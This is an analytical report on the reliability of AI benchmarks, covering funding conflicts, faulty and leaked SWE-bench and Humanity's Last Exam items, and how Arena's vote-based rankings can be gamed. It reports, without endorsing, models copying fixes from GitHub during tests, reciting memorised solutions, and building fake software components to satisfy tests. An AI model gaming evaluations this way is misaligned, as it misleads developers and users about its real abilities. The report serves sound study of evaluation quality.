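Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement. The FrontierMath Tier 4 score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was 87.8% in the first copy, 78% about three hours later and 83% the next day, which correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of 41. Astra's own score didn't change. OpenAI said it had made corrections so that the numbers reflected its best estimates. Any developer that publishes a competitor's score has a conflict of interest, whether or not it funded the benchmark.

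Two days before Astra's launch, Epoch AI released a benchmark that doesn't depend on secrecy. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 unsolved problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them public, as is the harness. Each model gets $300 of computing per problem and must produce a proof that a computer can check. Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none. Epoch AI could include Astra only because it had access to the model before release. Outside evaluators still need developers' goodwill for such early tests, even when a foundation funds their work.

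### The ties around Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has personal as well as financial links to developers. Scale AI, which made it with the Center for AI Safety, earns its money by selling data and related services to developers and other customers. In June 2025, five months after the benchmark's release, Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale AI for about $14 billion. Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta and now leads its AI work. Meta reports its models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam.

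Like Meta, xAI has a connection. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, became an adviser to xAI in 2023 and to Scale AI in 2024, taking a symbolic one-dollar salary from each. xAI featured the benchmark prominently when it launched Grok 4.

Meta invested after the organisers had chosen the original questions and published most of them, which limits what the investment can have affected. Because most of the questions are public, any developer can run the test and any specialist can dispute an answer. The investment could more easily influence later decisions, such as which disputed answers to correct and who may see the private questions.

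A Meta model that did far better on Humanity's Last Exam than on similar tests from unconnected builders would be a warning sign of a distorted result. So would a model that did well on the public questions and much worse on the private ones. Ties such as Wang's move to Meta are a reason to look for these patterns, but they aren't evidence that the patterns exist.

A test can also favour some developers for reasons unrelated to money. Humanity's Last Exam screened out questions that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could answer, which put those models at a disadvantage to others, including Meta's. The effect should have weakened as developers replaced the models.

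### Selling practice tasks and publishing the test

Scale AI, Mercor and Surge AI hire specialists to write tasks and judge answers, then sell this work to developers, who use it to train their models. All three also publish benchmarks. Scale AI produced SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks in which critics have found errors. Mercor's APEX covers professional work such as law and investment banking. Surge AI helped OpenAI write GSM8K, a well-known test of school mathematics, and has since released its own benchmarks.

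These companies are well placed to build benchmarks because they already employ lawyers, doctors and programmers and have systems for checking the work. But a benchmark is also an advertisement for them. When a model scores low, the company can sell its developer tasks to fix the weakness. A test that every model passes creates no such demand, so the company has a commercial reason to publish hard tests and less reason to remove questions that are hard only because they are unclear.

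A more serious problem arises when the practice tasks resemble the test. Suppose a company asks its lawyers to write 1,000 contract-review tasks, publishes 100 as a benchmark and sells the other 900 to one developer. A search of the developer's training data would find no copied test items, but its model was trained on tasks by the same writers, in the same format and with the same marking rules. A competitor that bought no tasks would therefore appear to have a worse model than it does.

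Some of the gain would be real, since 900 good exercises in contract review can teach a model to review contracts. A second test, written by lawyers with no connection to the seller, would help to separate that skill from familiarity with the seller's style. A model that gained 12 points on the seller's benchmark would mostly have learned the work if it also gained 11 on the second test, and mostly the seller's style if it gained only 2. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison because they don't know which developers bought which tasks.

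### How far the comparison with credit ratings holds

Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but since the 1970s borrowers have paid for most of them. A bank that wanted to sell a bundle of mortgages could choose the agency with the most favourable opinion, so a strict agency risked losing business. Many bundles with the highest rating collapsed in the 2007–2008 financial crisis.

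The closest match in AI is a developer that pays for an evaluation of its own model. xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4, and the vote-based leaderboard Arena sells evaluations to developers that it ranks. Payment doesn't guarantee a good result. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, solving one problem out of 48, though connection errors affected eight attempts, most of which counted as failures. Epoch AI had kept the right to publish whatever it found, and it published the score.

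FrontierMath fits the comparison less well. OpenAI paid for the questions, but Epoch AI also uses them to test OpenAI's competitors, so a lenient test would have raised their scores too. OpenAI's funding gave it a different advantage, which was early access to most of the questions.

A credit rating is an opinion about the future, so an agency can be generous when it assigns the rating. A benchmark score usually follows from a fixed rule, so there is more room for generosity in choosing the items and harness than in grading. Repayment or default eventually provides a check on a bond's rating, but no comparable event reveals that a model's score was too high.

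Developers can also choose their evaluators more freely than borrowers could. Financial rules required many banks and insurers to hold highly rated bonds, so borrowers needed a rating from one of a few recognised agencies. A developer whose model does badly on one benchmark can usually quote its score on another, without finding a lenient evaluator or paying anyone.

Companies that sell training tasks and publish similar tests also resemble the agencies in helping customers get better results. Before the crisis, banks could use the agencies' own rating models to adjust a bundle of mortgages until it just qualified for the highest grade. Practice tasks bought from a benchmark's maker can similarly help a developer's model score higher. But practice can also make the model better at the work, whereas adjusting the bundle did nothing to help homeowners repay their mortgages.

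## How many test items are wrong or leaked?

A benchmark's scores depend on the quality of its items, no matter who pays for it. Reviewers have found faults in about 6% of the questions in MMLU, at least 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and about 30% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. Some faults cause a model's correct work to fail, while others let incomplete work pass. A model can also pass because the solution was in its training data.

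The SWE-bench tests are the best-documented case, because an AI developer, one of the benchmarks' own makers and outside researchers have all examined them.

### How a bug fix becomes a test item

The original benchmark, *SWE-bench* (2023), has 2,294 problems from 12 open-source projects written in Python and hosted on GitHub. Users there report a bug or request a feature in a post called an issue, and a programmer responds with a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The pull request usually adds or edits tests, which are small programs that check whether the change works.

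The builders turn this history into test items as follows:

1. They choose a pull request that resolved an issue.
2. They restore the project's code to its state before the fix.
3. They give the model the old code and the text of the issue, but not the fix or the tests.
4. They apply the model's changes and run the hidden tests.

Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others, called regression tests, pass before and after the fix, and show whether the model has broken something that used to work. The model gets credit only if its code passes every test. In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 45 of the 2,294 problems (1.96%).

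This method yields realistic problems that a program can grade. But programmers write such tests to check one particular fix, and another good fix may fail them. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The issue was a request to stop a date form from crashing when someone enters a very large year. The hidden test passes only if the form returns exactly "0-0-0", which does not appear in the issue. A model that stops the crash and returns what the user typed, as the form already does for other invalid dates, gets no credit.

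OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove flaws like this. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed clear and fair.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It took 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. A further team checked every fault they reported. The results appeared on 23 February in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026):

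| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The tests for one task from Pylint, a program that looks for mistakes in Python code, require the fix to be written in a particular way. The issue asks for Pylint's diagram tool to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a value holds. The original programmer wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests load it by that name, but the issue doesn't mention the name. A model that writes an equally good function under another name fails before the tests check anything.

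One task from the algebra package SymPy has tests that check more than its description asks for. One of SymPy's functions finds the whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. It missed the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, 0 solves x⁵ ≡ 289 (mod 17), because 289 is 17 × 17. The description asks only for a fix to this bug, but the original pull request resolved three issues and its tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two issues.

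The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The best model failed 19.1% of the benchmark, so flawed tasks could account for most of its failures. The share of flawed tasks may be higher, since OpenAI didn't audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. But a flawed task isn't always impossible, and OpenAI became suspicious when its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible.

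### Fixes recalled from memory

One of those 31 tasks comes from Django. Its tests require a setting named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django may have added a setting of that name around version 4.1. The model had learned the name from the project's later history.

OpenAI then checked for leaks in all 500 tasks. It used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task description, the original fix and the tests, and it could change its approach over 15 turns. A separate model judged how much each reply revealed about the task. When a reply revealed a lot, another judge checked whether GPT-5 had given the answer away in its questions.

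All three models reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote the exact change to Django's code after seeing part of one sentence from the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function in a task from the astronomy package Astropy, and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another Django fix, including the line numbers, when GPT-5 gave it only the task's ID.

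These transcripts are strong evidence that at least some tasks had leaked into the training data of all three developers, but much weaker evidence of how far the leaks raised anyone's score. OpenAI published examples but no count of the affected tasks, and a model that recites a fix when questioned might have solved the problem without having seen the fix in training. OpenAI also reported that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training, but gave no figure for the effect.

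Leaks matter most where the tests are too strict. A model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` can pass the Pylint task, while a model that programs better but has never seen the fix will fail it. As models approach the maximum score, more of the remaining points come from such tasks, so the score depends less on skill and more on memorization.

Similar issues affect older coding tests. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, cites a 2024 study of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. The study found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' results on the problems most and least similar to their training data. Some of that gap may not come from leakage, because common problems tend to be easier.

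OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### The withdrawn recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) introduced a Scale AI benchmark of 1,865 problems from 41 projects. Many require changes to several files and could take a professional hours or days. Deng and Da described every task as human-verified. Scale AI made 731 tasks public and kept the rest private. Each public task comes with a description of the problem and a list of requirements, which should leave less for a model to guess.

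To reduce contamination, Scale AI took the public tasks from projects with "copyleft" licences. These licences require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to publish it on the same terms, which gives companies a reason to keep such code out of their training data. But the fixes for these tasks are still on GitHub, where anyone can copy them.

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents then examined each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which often clarifies unclear instructions. A researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) to be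 broken.

Five experienced engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 (34.1% of the benchmark) to be broken. OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30% of the benchmark and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any broken tasks among them would raise the total.

OpenAI found tests that were too strict, tests that checked too little, descriptions that omitted requirements, and misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the online book catalogue OpenLibrary. The instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

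The score of 80.3%, or 587 passes and 144 failures, is hard to reconcile with this many broken tasks. Even if every failure was on a broken task, the model passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count (200 − 144), or 105 by the engineers' (249 − 144). The actual number is probably higher, because the model is unlikely to have solved every sound task.

Some of these passes may be incomplete fixes that weak tests failed to catch. The agents found weak tests in 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks), while the engineers named them as the most common fault in 9.4% (about 69). Even if the model passed all of these tasks, it must also have passed other broken tasks whose main fault was something else: at least 26 by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'.

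A model can pass such a task by guessing the missing requirement from the project's usual style, which takes skill, or by remembering the original fix. OpenAI found fewer signs of memorisation in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. Yet Ganhotra points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged possible memorisation in footnotes to their SWE-Bench Pro scores that spring, and kept reporting the scores.

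Models can also look up the answer while they work. Scale AI found that one leading model had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The 114-task difference amounts to nearly 16 points on the public benchmark. The auditors may also have been wrong about some tasks. A score of 80.3% does not show how many of the solutions were skilful guesses, remembered fixes or copied ones.

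### What OpenAI gained, and what outsiders found

OpenAI had an interest in discrediting SWE-Bench Pro. According to the comparison page Wombatech, the 80.3% score belonged to Claude Fable 5, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, had used the benchmark in its index of coding agents. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro in that index and 64 to 84 on its other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another benchmark in June, GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 overall and passed Claude Opus 4.8.

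The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI published the audit in the week it launched GPT-5.6 Sol. In China, Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) links the withdrawal to xAI's Grok 4.5, which had just overtaken OpenAI. It quotes users who accused OpenAI of changing the exam because it couldn't bear to lose.

There are also reasons to take the audit seriously. Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark weeks earlier because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI had also criticised SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had created itself. But Ganhotra objects that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task in either audit, so outsiders have to repeat the work to check its decisions.

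Aggarwal and Hu, at Purdue University, used two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, to find overly strict tests. They gave both models the description and hidden tests of each task. The prompt was to imagine competent programmers who know the project but haven't seen the tests, and to predict whether every reasonable fix they wrote would pass. A task counted as too strict only if both models predicted that some reasonable fixes would fail. On tasks that earlier reviews had classified, this method caught 89% of the strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones.

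It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). The method can miss faults and raise false alarms, but these results support OpenAI's finding that both benchmarks have many bad tasks. The 4% false-alarm rate may be too low, because the fair tasks used to measure it were unusually clear. All three of the original reviewers had approved them, and at least 90% of the leading systems had solved them.

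Aggarwal and Hu also measured how much the strict tests lower scores. They took 2,186 failed solutions to flagged tasks, submitted by the 30 best systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, and had a language model loosen the tests. With the looser tests, 61% of the solutions passed. Counting those as correct would raise a system's score by up to 12 points. Some of this gain is probably undeserved, because loosening a test can also let wrong solutions through. When they had the tests loosened for tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions passed.

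Weak tests cause the opposite error by accepting wrong solutions. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The stronger tests rejected about 20% of the solutions that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 systems, and every system changed rank. At that rate, a system with 400 accepted solutions would lose about 80, or 16 percentage points. The two kinds of error may partly cancel out in an average score, but they affect some systems more than others, so the ranking can still be wrong.

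### Scale AI's repaired version

Scale AI responded to the faults with a new version of the benchmark in October 2026, made with Reflection AI, another AI company. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe how 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the tasks that AI agents had flagged. The team repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and removed 89:

| Fault | Repaired | Removed |
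|---|---|---|
| Tests demand something that the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Faulty grading software or computing environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The 480 repaired or removed tasks are 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. Most of the difference comes from the 247 tasks with faults in the grading software or environment, such as a program that ran all of a project's tests when it needed only a few. The faults in the first three rows of the table are similar to those OpenAI looked for. They affect 190 tasks, or 26% of the benchmark, which is close to the 200 that OpenAI's agents found. The benchmark's maker had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults, so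 this agreement is good evidence for OpenAI's estimate, even if the two lists contain different tasks.

Repairing a strict task can make it too easy, for example if the new instructions describe the original fix. Scale AI's engineers therefore described the behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the original programmer achieved it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the old task nor the original fix, then had to solve the task from the new instructions. The team kept the repair only if this solution passed the hidden tests. If the fault was in the tests, the engineers usually removed the task, because rewriting a test would change what it measures.

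In one repaired task, the model must list the applications on a Mac. The hidden test checked for the name "Sample", but a model that followed the instructions would report "Sample.app". No system had solved the old version. After the engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems in a comparison solved the task.

The new harness blocks the internet while a model works, except for the connection to the model. It then applies the model's changes to a clean copy of the project before grading them. This second step catches models that tamper with their own computing environment. Some models that couldn't download a software component built a fake one that satisfied the tests.

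Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the repaired benchmark's 642 tasks, scoring 99.4%. The weakest of the 11 systems tested scored 87.2%. These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier 80.3%, because the models, instructions and set of tasks all changed, but they suggest that faulty tasks caused many of the failures on the old version. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that a model can still reproduce a fix from its training data when the internet is blocked, so part of the 99.4% may come from memorized fixes.

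### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

The answer keys for written questions can be wrong too. In 2025 FutureHouse used outside specialists and its own AI agent for searching the scientific literature to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. Whether the other 20% were right depended on how the reader understood the question.

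One question asks which noble gas made up the smallest share of Earth's matter in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only a few atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may not behave like a noble gas and doesn't appear in published figures for Earth's noble gases.

FutureHouse blamed the way the organisers chose and checked questions. Question writers had to come up with questions that leading models got wrong, while reviewers didn't have to verify an answer's full explanation if this would take more than five minutes. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted. FutureHouse builds research agents and benefits from showing that its agents can find such errors, but anyone can check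 its objections against the published literature.

Phan and colleagues, who made the benchmark, responded with their own review in a revised version of their paper. They reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, which they considered closer to FutureHouse's method. They added that experts disagree about as often on other difficult tests, and that doctors often disagree about complex cases.

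The two sides therefore differ mainly over how much disagreement among experts makes a question faulty. Disagreement among doctors may be normal, but the organisers had asked for questions with one objectively correct answer, and a question that divides experts doesn't meet that standard.

The effect on the benchmark as a whole could be small. FutureHouse's 29% is about 93 questions, or 3.7% of the 2,500. FutureHouse didn't check the other subjects, and the error rate may be lower in mathematics, where a calculation can often settle the answer.

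### Why keeping the hardest questions collects mistakes

Keeping only questions that models fail raises the share of wrong answer keys, even if the question writers are careful. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them (5%) have a wrong key. The models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, which leaves 190. They also answer many of the other 50 correctly, but those answers don't match the key and are scored as failures, so all 50 stay in. Of the 240 questions left in the benchmark, 50 (21%) have a wrong key.

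In general, if w is the share of submitted questions with a wrong key and s is the share of sound questions that the models solve, the share of wrong keys among the questions that remain is

w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − s)).

The problem gets worse as models improve. With 5% of wrong keys at the start, the formula gives:

| Sound questions that the models solve | Wrong keys among the questions kept |
|---|---|
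| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 95% | 51% |
| 99% | 84% |

The calculation leaves out two things that reduce the number of wrong keys. A model sometimes makes the same mistake as the question's author, which gets the question rejected, and human reviewers catch some errors later. Still, a solution rate of 80% is realistic. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 questions got past the models, or about one in five, compared with 24% in the example.

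The same effect appears in the hardest tasks of an old benchmark, even if nobody selected the tasks this way. In SWE-bench Verified, Aggarwal and Hu flagged only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of the top systems solved, but 85% of those that none solved. This helps explain why OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the tasks that o3 struggled with, far above any estimate for the whole benchmark. Once the best models solve nearly everything else, a developer that works on the last few failures may be training its model to match the benchmark's mistakes.

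MMLU's makers collected multiple-choice questions from practice exams and similar sources in 2020 and didn't keep only those that models failed, but the test still contains errors. In 2023 the YouTube channel AI Explained reported wrong answer keys and questions with missing text. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) then estimated that 6.5% of the benchmark's questions contain an error, based on a review of 5,700 questions, 100 from each of the 57 subjects. The rate reached 57% in virology.

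A model that answered every sound question in MMLU correctly and missed every faulty one would score about 93.5%, so once leading models passed 90%, faulty questions could explain most of what they still missed. If the questions first written for Humanity's Last Exam had MMLU's error rate, and 80% of the sound ones were dropped because models solved them, about 26% of the remaining questions would be faulty. That is between the makers' estimate of 18% and FutureHouse's 29%, so an ordinary rate of mistakes by question writers could explain the result.

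In October, a smaller version of Humanity's Last Exam, HLE-Diamond, replaced it in the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, all open-answer, with another language model comparing each answer with the key. This format doesn't correct wrong keys, but specialists can check 1,000 questions more thoroughly than the original's 2,500, as long as they also check questions that models answer "correctly", since a model may have made the same mistake as the question's author.

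## What does a leaderboard built on public votes reward?

A leaderboard based on public votes has no answer key that could be wrong. Arena, the best-known example, asks visitors to its website which of two answers they prefer. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It was later called LMArena, and it is now a company. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often quote its rankings when they launch models, so developers have a lot to gain from pleasing its voters.

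### How votes become a score

In an Arena battle, a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. Visitors write their own prompts, so there is no fixed set of questions for a model to memorise.

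A simple count of wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings in chess. It gives each model a score R and looks for the scores that best fit all the votes, assuming that model i beats model j with probability

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400)).

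Only the difference between two scores matters:

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 11 | 51.6% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The formula also lets us compare models that have never been paired in a battle. If A is 100 points ahead of B, and B is 100 points ahead of C, A should win 76% of its battles with C.

Luck affects these scores. After n votes on battles against opponents of similar strength, a model's share of wins has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. Near a 50% share, each additional percentage point of wins adds about 7 points to the score. The standard error of the score is therefore about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. The true error is somewhat larger because the opponents' scores are also uncertain.

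### What voters notice

Voters can easily see whether an answer is clear, friendly and well laid out, but they often can't tell whether it is correct, because many ask questions they don't know the answer to. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison observed in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do better.

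Arena tries to remove part of this effect with "style control", which adds features such as length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model. In simplified form, the probability becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri − βx)/400)),

where x is the difference in style between the two answers and β is the value of that difference in points, which Arena estimates from the votes. Suppose voters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 57% of the time. The extra length is then worth about 50 points, and style control stops a long-winded model from gaining those points in the ranking.

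If longer answers tend to contain more useful information, style control may take away credit that a model deserves. It also can't correct for flattery or a confident tone unless Arena measures them. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes on web-search answers differently, so it went back to the uncorrected formula on its web-search leaderboard while it studied the problem.

The ranking also depends on who votes and what they ask. Arena's visitors have included many software developers. One released set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. In November 2025, Arena added a ranking based on the 5.5% of prompts it considers expert-level, and eight rankings for occupational fields such as law and medicine. Scale AI had launched a rival leaderboard two months earlier. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System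 to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that the leaderboard uses votes from contributors in more than 100 countries and ranks models separately by region, profession and age group.

### The Llama 4 version made for voters

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" appeared near the top of Arena's leaderboard, but it wasn't the version people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this model to suit human preferences.

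Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked only 32nd. The votes for the experimental version were genuine, but Meta's users couldn't get that version, and it probably owed much of its high rank to being tuned for voters' tastes.

### Private tests before a launch

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under codenames. Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed how heavily some developers used this option. The study used several sources covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. To find the hidden models, the researchers also collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and examined the models' replies about their identity.

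The researchers found 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for questions about images. They found no private models from academic labs. A developer could see the scores of all its variants, release the best one and leave the other scores unpublished.

The research arm of Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena, led the study. Singh and colleagues disclosed this and said they began investigating because Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than its competitors. Cohere could gain from changes to the rules, but competing on Arena also gave the researchers data that outsiders lacked.

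In its reply, Arena denied that it had favoured anyone or kept its policy secret. In March 2024 it had published rules for testing unreleased models, and it said any developer could submit as many variants as its system could handle. It also said that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues counted four from Cohere, all for their own experiments, but their count covered only the main leaderboard and the first three months of the year.

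Arena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the rules were public but didn't spell out this practice. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* now includes that statement. Even if every developer knows the rule, it mainly helps those that can afford to produce dozens of variants.

Arena also stressed that it publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases. This answer disappointed Willison because it didn't address the developer's freedom to choose the top-scoring variant and hide the rest. He asked Arena to disclose how many variants a developer had tested and how each one had scored.

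### How much of the winner's lead is luck

Suppose a developer submits several variants that are equally good. Their scores will still differ by chance, and the highest will probably overstate the quality of the model. On average, the best of ten variants scores 1.54 standard errors above their common true score. Using the standard errors given earlier, the expected gain from luck is:

| Variants tested | Gain in standard errors | Points, with 1,000 votes each | Points, with 3,000 votes each |
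|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Arena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. A gain of 11 points means winning 51.6% of votes instead of 50%. This small gain can move a model up several places where many models have similar scores.

Singh and colleagues suggested much larger gains. Their simulation gave about 100 points from ten variants according to their summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants according to the main text. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. The objection is sound, because the result depends almost entirely on that spread. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, ten times the standard error with 3,000 votes.

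The researchers also ran a real test, submitting the same Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling Arena. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the error margins overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But this doesn't answer the criticism that a developer can choose the luckier result.

The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. The two versions scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them. The published margins of error imply a standard error of about 17 points for this difference, which makes it just significant at the 5% level, so some of it is probably real.

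A developer that tests different variants gains from both luck and real differences. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of s, and each measured score has a standard error of e, the best measured score should exceed the variants' average by

c√(s² + e²),

where c is the gain in standard errors from the table. The real share of this gain is s²/(s² + e²), and the rest is luck. With 27 variants, 3,000 votes each and a true spread of 15 points, the winner would score about 33 points above the average. About 28 of those points would be real and 5 would be luck.

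Votes cast after the release correct only the 5 points of the advantage that came from luck. If Arena discarded the old votes, the expected advantage from luck would disappear at once. If it kept 3,000 old votes and added 2,000 new ones, about 3 of the 5 points would remain, and fewer as more votes came in. The other 28 points would stay, because new visitors with the same tastes would also prefer the winning variant.

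Arena says that helping developers find their best models is a good thing. Arena is right that the chosen variant deserves its score as a measure of what its voters like, but the variant they like best may not be the most accurate or useful. The 27 tests also give a developer an advantage over a competitor that has to choose its release without them. In the example, the developer would finish ahead of a competitor that could submit only one variant, even if the competitor's typical variant were 20 points better than the developer's.

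### Who learns from the visitors' prompts

Each battle also gives developers data. A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt that visitors send to it, and can use them for training. Singh and colleagues estimated how the data from all battles was divided:

| Recipient | Share of the data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| Other developers of proprietary models | 21.8% |
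| 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

Arena disputed an earlier version of the last figure, 8.8%, and said open models made up 40.9%. The two sides mostly disagreed about definitions. The open-weight and open-source models in the table add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

Large developers got more data partly because Arena showed their models more often. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of the battles in the researchers' sample, while the highest figure for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Developers also get data from private variants. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

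Old prompts can help a developer prepare for new ones. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Arena has since limited how often a very common prompt can count, which removes about 10% of votes.

To find out how much the data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model. All three got the same amount of training, but Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the mix. The researchers tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B:

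| Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of wins more than doubled, while the MMLU score stayed about the same or fell slightly. Singh and colleagues concluded that the gain was specific to prompts like Arena's.

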